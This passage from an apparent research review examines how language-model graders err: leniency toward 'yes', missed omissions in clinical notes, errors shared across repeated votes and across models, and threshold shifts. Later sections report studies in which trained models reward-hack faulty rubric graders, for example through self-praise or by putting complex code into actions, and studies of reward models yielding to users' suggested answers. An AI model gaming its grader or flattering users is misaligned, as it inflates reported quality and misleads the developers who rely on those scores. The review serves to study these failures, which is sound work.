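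Another proposed cause of leniency in models is a preference for particular answer words. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and "yes" may get a higher probability whatever the question is. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* cites work from 2021 in which models favoured labels that were frequent in the prompt's examples, labels that came late in the prompt, and words that are common in general. There is good experimental evidence for this preference, since it appears even when the input has no content. Its origin is less certain, because a model may also split its probability among several ways of writing the same answer.

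This is the proposed cause most like acquiescence, but it does not predict leniency in general, because some models favour "yes" and others "no". The questionnaire study of 56 models also found bias in both directions, and Meyer and colleagues conclude that training models to please cannot simply explain the bias.

Training language models to please people plausibly causes some of their wrongful approvals. Developers train chatbots using reward models, which score answers by how likely people are to prefer them. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on questions to which a user had added a suggested answer. When a reward model had originally preferred the right answer, a wrong suggestion made it switch to the user's answer in 12% to 87% of cases, depending on the model and the questions. A chatbot trained on such scores would learn to agree with users.

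This evidence is indirect because a grader usually isn't given a user's opinion. Some evidence also counts against the idea. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* cites a test of nine models on 2,578 pairs of questions, in which training on human feedback made models less sensitive to the wordings that bias people. A direct test would train two versions of the same grader, only one of them to please users, and compare how often each wrongly answers yes.

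The third proposed cause, that fluent text makes omissions hard to notice, has the best experimental support. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied graders that compare a doctor's note with a transcript of the consultation. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with an intact note and a version that omitted, added or altered one fact. Eight versions of a grader scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs with an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% of pairs with an omitted one. Ties counted as half, so guessing would give 50%.

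Fox and colleagues suggest that an omission leaves the grader with no text to point to. If so, rewording the question should not help much, but naming the missing fact should. When a yes/no grader was asked only whether the note's contents were accurate, it flagged 10% of the notes with omissions and 9% of the intact ones. Asking it to check for completeness as well raised these rates to 40% and 32%, so the change mostly lowered its threshold for flagging any note. Two other methods first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. They flagged 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions, but only 3% and 6% of the intact ones. Some of this gain may come from the extra reasoning these methods allowed.

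People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors reviewing messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the errors, whether they were omissions or false statements. The task was different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The analogy with acquiescence assumes that a grader's excess "yes" verdicts don't depend on the content of the answer. This premise is false for a grader that gives too many "yes" verdicts because it overlooks omissions, since those verdicts depend on what the answer contains and lacks. It is closer to true for a grader that is simply biased toward the word "yes".

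One defence of the analogy is that a correction based on human labels does not depend on why the grader is lenient. If a grader wrongly accepts 40% of bad answers, the Rogan–Gladen formula treats all of those errors alike. This is a good argument for human-labelled anchors, but not for reversed criteria, which remove only the part of the error that occurs regardless of content.

### Stability across criteria and tasks

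About half of the variation in people's acquiescence on a given occasion persists over eight years, and essay raters drift enough that exam boards keep checking them. A fixed version of a model has the advantage that it does not tire or gain experience. Its leniency can still change a great deal with the criterion, as the results on chemistry and health answers showed, and with the rest of the prompt.

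Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured leniency as the share of a grader's errors in which it accepted a wrong answer. They had ten models check 600 answers against known solutions, using instructions with three levels of detail. Average accuracy was 96.5% and hardly depended on the instructions, but the most detailed instructions lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points. Switching models changed leniency by up to 56.1 points.

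These changes involve few verdicts. A grader with 96.5% accuracy makes about 21 errors on 600 answers, so a change of 28.9 points amounts to about six verdicts. Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated the graders' verdict as correct wherever at least 90% of the 60 combinations of model and settings agreed, which covered 553 of the 600 answers, so their figures would not show any leniency that nearly all the graders shared.

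On less clear-cut questions, the imbalance between the two kinds of error can be much larger. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark about human rights, the grader Fanar missed about 14 violations for every acceptable answer it wrongly flagged. A different prompt without examples raised the ratio to about 20, and adding worked examples lowered it to about five. ChatGPT, however, wrongly flagged acceptable answers more often than it missed violations.

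Earlier work on an unrelated problem can also shift a grader's threshold. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, asked three models to check solutions to math problems. In one condition, the prompt also contained a finished exchange in which the model had checked and repaired the solution to a different problem. In all 15 combinations of model and wording, the models rejected correct solutions less often with this exchange in the prompt than with an equally long one about something else. The differences ranged from 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points.

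Mazaheri and Mazaheri report that Ministral-3-14B, with no earlier exchange, accepted 30.9% of correct solutions and rejected 96.9% of faulty ones. After an earlier repair, it accepted 37.4% and rejected 95.7%. By the signal detection formulas, its discrimination barely changed, from 1.37 to 1.40, while its threshold fell from 1.18 to 1.02 above neutral, so it was still severe, but less so. The extra leniency was an improvement here, because one of the researchers examined 50 of the model's original wrongful rejections and found that 41 were simply mistakes. Not every model became more lenient. Mazaheri and Mazaheri had excluded two Gemma models because changes in the instructions hardly affected them, and one of these became slightly more severe after the earlier exchange.

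Developers can partly control how stable a model grader's severity is. They can fix the model, the prompt and the rest of the context, then measure severity separately for each criterion. Exam boards cannot hold a human rater constant in this way. The premise that severity is stable becomes more plausible as it is limited to narrower conditions, but each new criterion then needs its own human labels, and a single severity figure for the grader as a whole means very little.

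### Clean reversal

About one in five human answers to a reversed survey item fall on the same side of the scale as the answer to the original, in some cases because the person misread the reversed item. Language-model graders also change their verdicts when a question is reworded with a negation that keeps its meaning, so their answers, too, depend on more than the question's direction.

Reversing the question does not reveal an omission that the grader missed. If a note leaves out an allergy and the grader does not notice, it will answer yes when asked whether the note includes everything important and no when asked whether the note leaves out anything important. These answers are consistent, so the reversal test finds no bias, but the average of the two verdicts is still wrong. Reversal is more reliable when the criterion names the allergy, because the grader then has to look for the same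 sentence under either wording.

A defender of the analogy could reply that rubrics do not need mechanical reversals, because developers can write criteria that describe faults and give them negative weights. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a reward formula that allows this. An answer earns credit when the grader says yes to a positive criterion or no to a negative one. If a habit of saying yes adds *b* to the yes rate on every criterion, and negative criteria make up a share *r* of the total weight, then:

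error in the average reward = (1 − 2*r*) × *b*

This is the formula for a partly balanced questionnaire, and the error disappears when *r* is one half. Rubrics may be far from balanced. In the data that Mahmoud and colleagues used for training, every weight was positive, so all of *b* would pass into the reward. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics they examined went to criteria that require something to be present. Balancing such a rubric would mean writing many new criteria about faults, which would change what the rubric measures.

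### Independent errors

Two essay raters can check each other if they do not make the same mistakes. Human raters satisfy this premise only partly, since they share training and find the same essays difficult. For models, the question is how much a second opinion adds, and the answer depends on the correlation between errors. If every pair of votes has an error correlation of *ρ* (rho), then *n* votes contain about as much information as this number of independent ones:

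effective votes = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

The equivalent number of independent votes cannot exceed 1 ÷ *ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between votes, no matter how many votes there are. With a correlation of 0.5, a million votes are equivalent to no more than two independent ones.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured how strongly errors correlate across repeated votes by the same model. Each model judged which of two answers was better in 419 deliberately misleading comparisons, with settings that made its output partly random. The correlation between errors in repeated votes by the same model was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models.

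A thousand people surveyed have different memories, educations and habits, so many of their individual errors cancel out. A thousand calls to one model share the same training and prompt, and differ only in the random choice of words, which seldom changes the verdict. At a correlation of 0.94, a thousand votes carry as much information as 1.06 independent ones. The calls give a precise estimate of how often that model answers yes to that question, but if it is wrong 95% of the time on a particular comparison, more calls only make a wrong majority more certain.

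Yang, Hou and Yang found that larger juries hardly helped. The smallest Qwen3 model was right on 46.3% of the comparisons with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. This model is a poor example because it did worse than a coin toss, so its accuracy would have fallen with a larger jury if the errors had been independent. Across all the repeated-vote juries, predictions that assumed independence were typically off by about eight points on this test, while predictions that used the measured correlation were off by less than one.

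Using different models helps less than one might expect, because their errors tend to overlap. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies decide how pairs of statements were related, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The nine models were worth only 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes, and asking them to reason step by step made their errors more alike. In one set of 1,000 items, all nine agreed on 319 and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%. *SynthAVE* (2026), which labelled products for online shops, found that 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new prompt for a model already in use helped little.

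More accurate graders may share more of their remaining errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 comparisons. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56. Part of this correlation may come from mistakes in the answer key, which make all good graders appear wrong on the same comparisons. A few such mistakes have a larger effect when the graders make few errors.

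| Votes | Error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| Any number from one Qwen3 model | 0.94–0.97 | at most 1.06 |
| Any number from one MiniMax model | 0.66–0.71 | at most 1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Nine models from seven companies | 0.33–0.39 | 2.2–2.5 |
| Five small open models with two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
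| Ten people | 0.08–0.16 | 4.0–5.8 |

The human figures come from Kohli, with the correlations calculated from the formula. They make human panels look somewhat better than they are. Kohli drew ten labels at random from the 100 for each item, which leaves out any habits that a real panel of ten might share. The correct answer was also the majority view of the same 100 people. Even so, ten people counted for well under ten independent votes, so human panels only partly satisfy the premise too.

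A panel with more independent votes can also be less accurate. On the 400 comparisons that Hossain and colleagues used, the votes of ten small models were equivalent to more independent votes than those of three leading models, but a majority of the ten was right only 60% of the time, against 93% for the three.

Hossain and colleagues propose estimating shared errors from a small set of trusted examples. This prevents false confidence, although it does not make the graders more independent. In simulations where ten graders each compared two systems on 100 questions, treating the results as 1,000 separate observations gave a statistically significant difference in 79% of comparisons on one type of question. Treating them as 100 observations, one per question, did so in 52%. More sophisticated ways of counting the votes achieve less. Kohli tried several, including some that used the correct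 answers to set the weights, and the best reliable one closed 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters.

### Work that does not adapt

The analogy assumes that the work being graded has not been adapted to the grader. This is not strictly true of people, since students learn what examiners like and teachers prepare them for the rubric. But a student gets back only a handful of marked essays a year, often from different raters. In reinforcement learning, the same grader scores many of a model's answers, and each round of training changes the model in whatever direction raised its scores.

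A grader's leniency does no harm in training if it doesn't depend on what an answer contains. Training usually reinforces the answers whose rewards are above average for their prompt, so adding the same amount to every reward changes nothing. A grader that accepts answers at random only makes the differences between rewards smaller and noisier. Training can exploit only errors that depend on content, such as a tendency to accept vague or incomplete answers. This premise therefore fails because the first one does.

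In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the effect by planting known faults in a grader. They added a bonus of 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as certain words, a blessing, a fixed layout or praise of itself. They tried four features on two sets of tasks, and the model being trained learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations. It began to do so after 68 to 478 training steps, and tended to begin earlier when the feature was already correlated with good answers.

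Exploiting the grader also made the models worse at the task. On a test of health advice, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with the ordinary grader, and 36.1 after training with a grader that rewarded self-praise. The experiment establishes cause and effect, but the planted bonus for self-praise was large, and natural grader errors may be harder to find.

Two other experiments used a grader's natural errors. Mahmoud and colleagues trained models on medical and scientific questions with GPT-4o mini, a weak grader, and compared its verdicts with those of three stronger models. Before training, the grader wrongly accepted criteria in 10% of its medical verdicts and 20% of its scientific ones. During training, among the criteria it had newly begun to accept since the last check, the share that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% for medicine and from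 63% to 75% for science. These shares aren't comparable with the figures from before training, which are percentages of all the grader's verdicts.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) also used GPT-4o mini as the grader during training and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same answers every 20 steps. On medical questions, the scores from both graders rose at first. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's kept rising and reached 72%. Yang, Guo and colleagues point out that a grader with a constant bias could not produce this pattern, because its score would stay the same distance from the true one.

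Error rates measured before training are misleading in this situation. Suppose that 30% of criteria are really met, and the grader accepts 96% of the met ones and 20% of the unmet ones. Its yes rate is 43%, from which the Rogan–Gladen formula correctly recovers 30%. The model then learns to write answers that are no better but that make the grader accept 60% of the unmet criteria. The yes rate rises to 71%, and the formula with the old error rates gives:

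estimated true rate = (0.708 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ (0.96 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.67

The corrected estimate of quality more than doubles, although quality has not changed. These numbers are invented but not extreme. In the last 200 steps of the medical experiment, GPT-4o mini wrongly accepted more than half of what Claude rejected.

Measuring the grader's errors again during training, with human labels on the newest answers, would keep the estimate of average quality accurate, and prediction-powered inference already requires this. New measurements would not stop the model from learning to produce answers that the grader wrongly accepts, because the reward for each answer would still come from the faulty grader.

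Training with a stronger grader reduces the problem. When Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger models rejected 15% to 28% of newly accepted criteria, with no upward trend. But good grading cannot make up for a poor rubric. After medical training with this grader, models that judged by the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of prompts, while the same kind of models judging without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78%. The trained answers covered more points but were longer and less accurate.

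Developers can also change what the grader checks. Yang, Guo and colleagues randomly left out part of each rubric at every training step, so that no single trick always raised the score. On scientific questions with their largest model, leaving out about half of the criteria raised Claude's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%. The score still fell by 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without this change. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) revise the rubric itself. Their system writes deliberately weak answers, adds criteria for faults that the rubric missed, and removes criteria that evasive answers can meet. These rubrics gave better training results than other automatically written ones, although Tkachenko and colleagues did not keep revising them as the model learned.

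One extra check is sometimes enough to stop an agent from exploiting a model grader. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, describes an agent that learned during training to put increasingly complex code into its actions, which led the grader to accept them wrongly. Adding a style check stopped this. The fix depended on the developers noticing the trick, and an error that looks like a good answer would be harder to spot.

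### Experiments that only models allow

Researchers can also do more with a model grader than the analogy suggests. A person who answers the same question twice may remember the first answer, so survey researchers have to wait or change the subject before asking again, whereas a model can start each trial with no memory of the last. Meyer and colleagues gave every model each questionnaire item in a fresh context, which rules out the carry-over between items that affects people.

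Repeated verdicts also reveal small changes that a single verdict would not show, such as a shift in the chance of a "yes" from 60% to 70%. Mazaheri and Mazaheri therefore asked for eight verdicts on each solution. When they repeated two conditions three months later, the rates of wrongful rejection matched to at least five decimal places. No panel of essay raters could reproduce its results that closely, although a developer who rents a model from a provider may find that the version has changed.

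Researchers can also change one thing and hold everything else fixed. Mazaheri and Mazaheri gave their models exactly the same task, character for character, with and without an earlier exchange before it. They then repeated the whole experiment with five wordings of the instruction, and more than once the wording they had chosen in advance was atypical. Fox and colleagues deleted single facts from notes and asked for 14,568 judgments, far more than they could have asked of a group of doctors.

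Researchers can sometimes directly read the probability that a model grader assigns to each answer. Graders that assign "yes" probabilities of 51% and 99% can give the same verdict, but only the first is close to its threshold. With human raters, researchers have to infer how close a rater is to the threshold from many answers, or ask how confident the rater is.

Probabilities can also help during training. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model being trained write answers while seeing the rubric, then compared how probable it found those answers with and without the rubric. The closer the two probabilities were, the more the model had learned to follow the rubric without seeing it. In training with the weak grader, this measure stopped improving within 100 steps of the peak in the stronger models' scores, while the weak grader's own scores kept rising.
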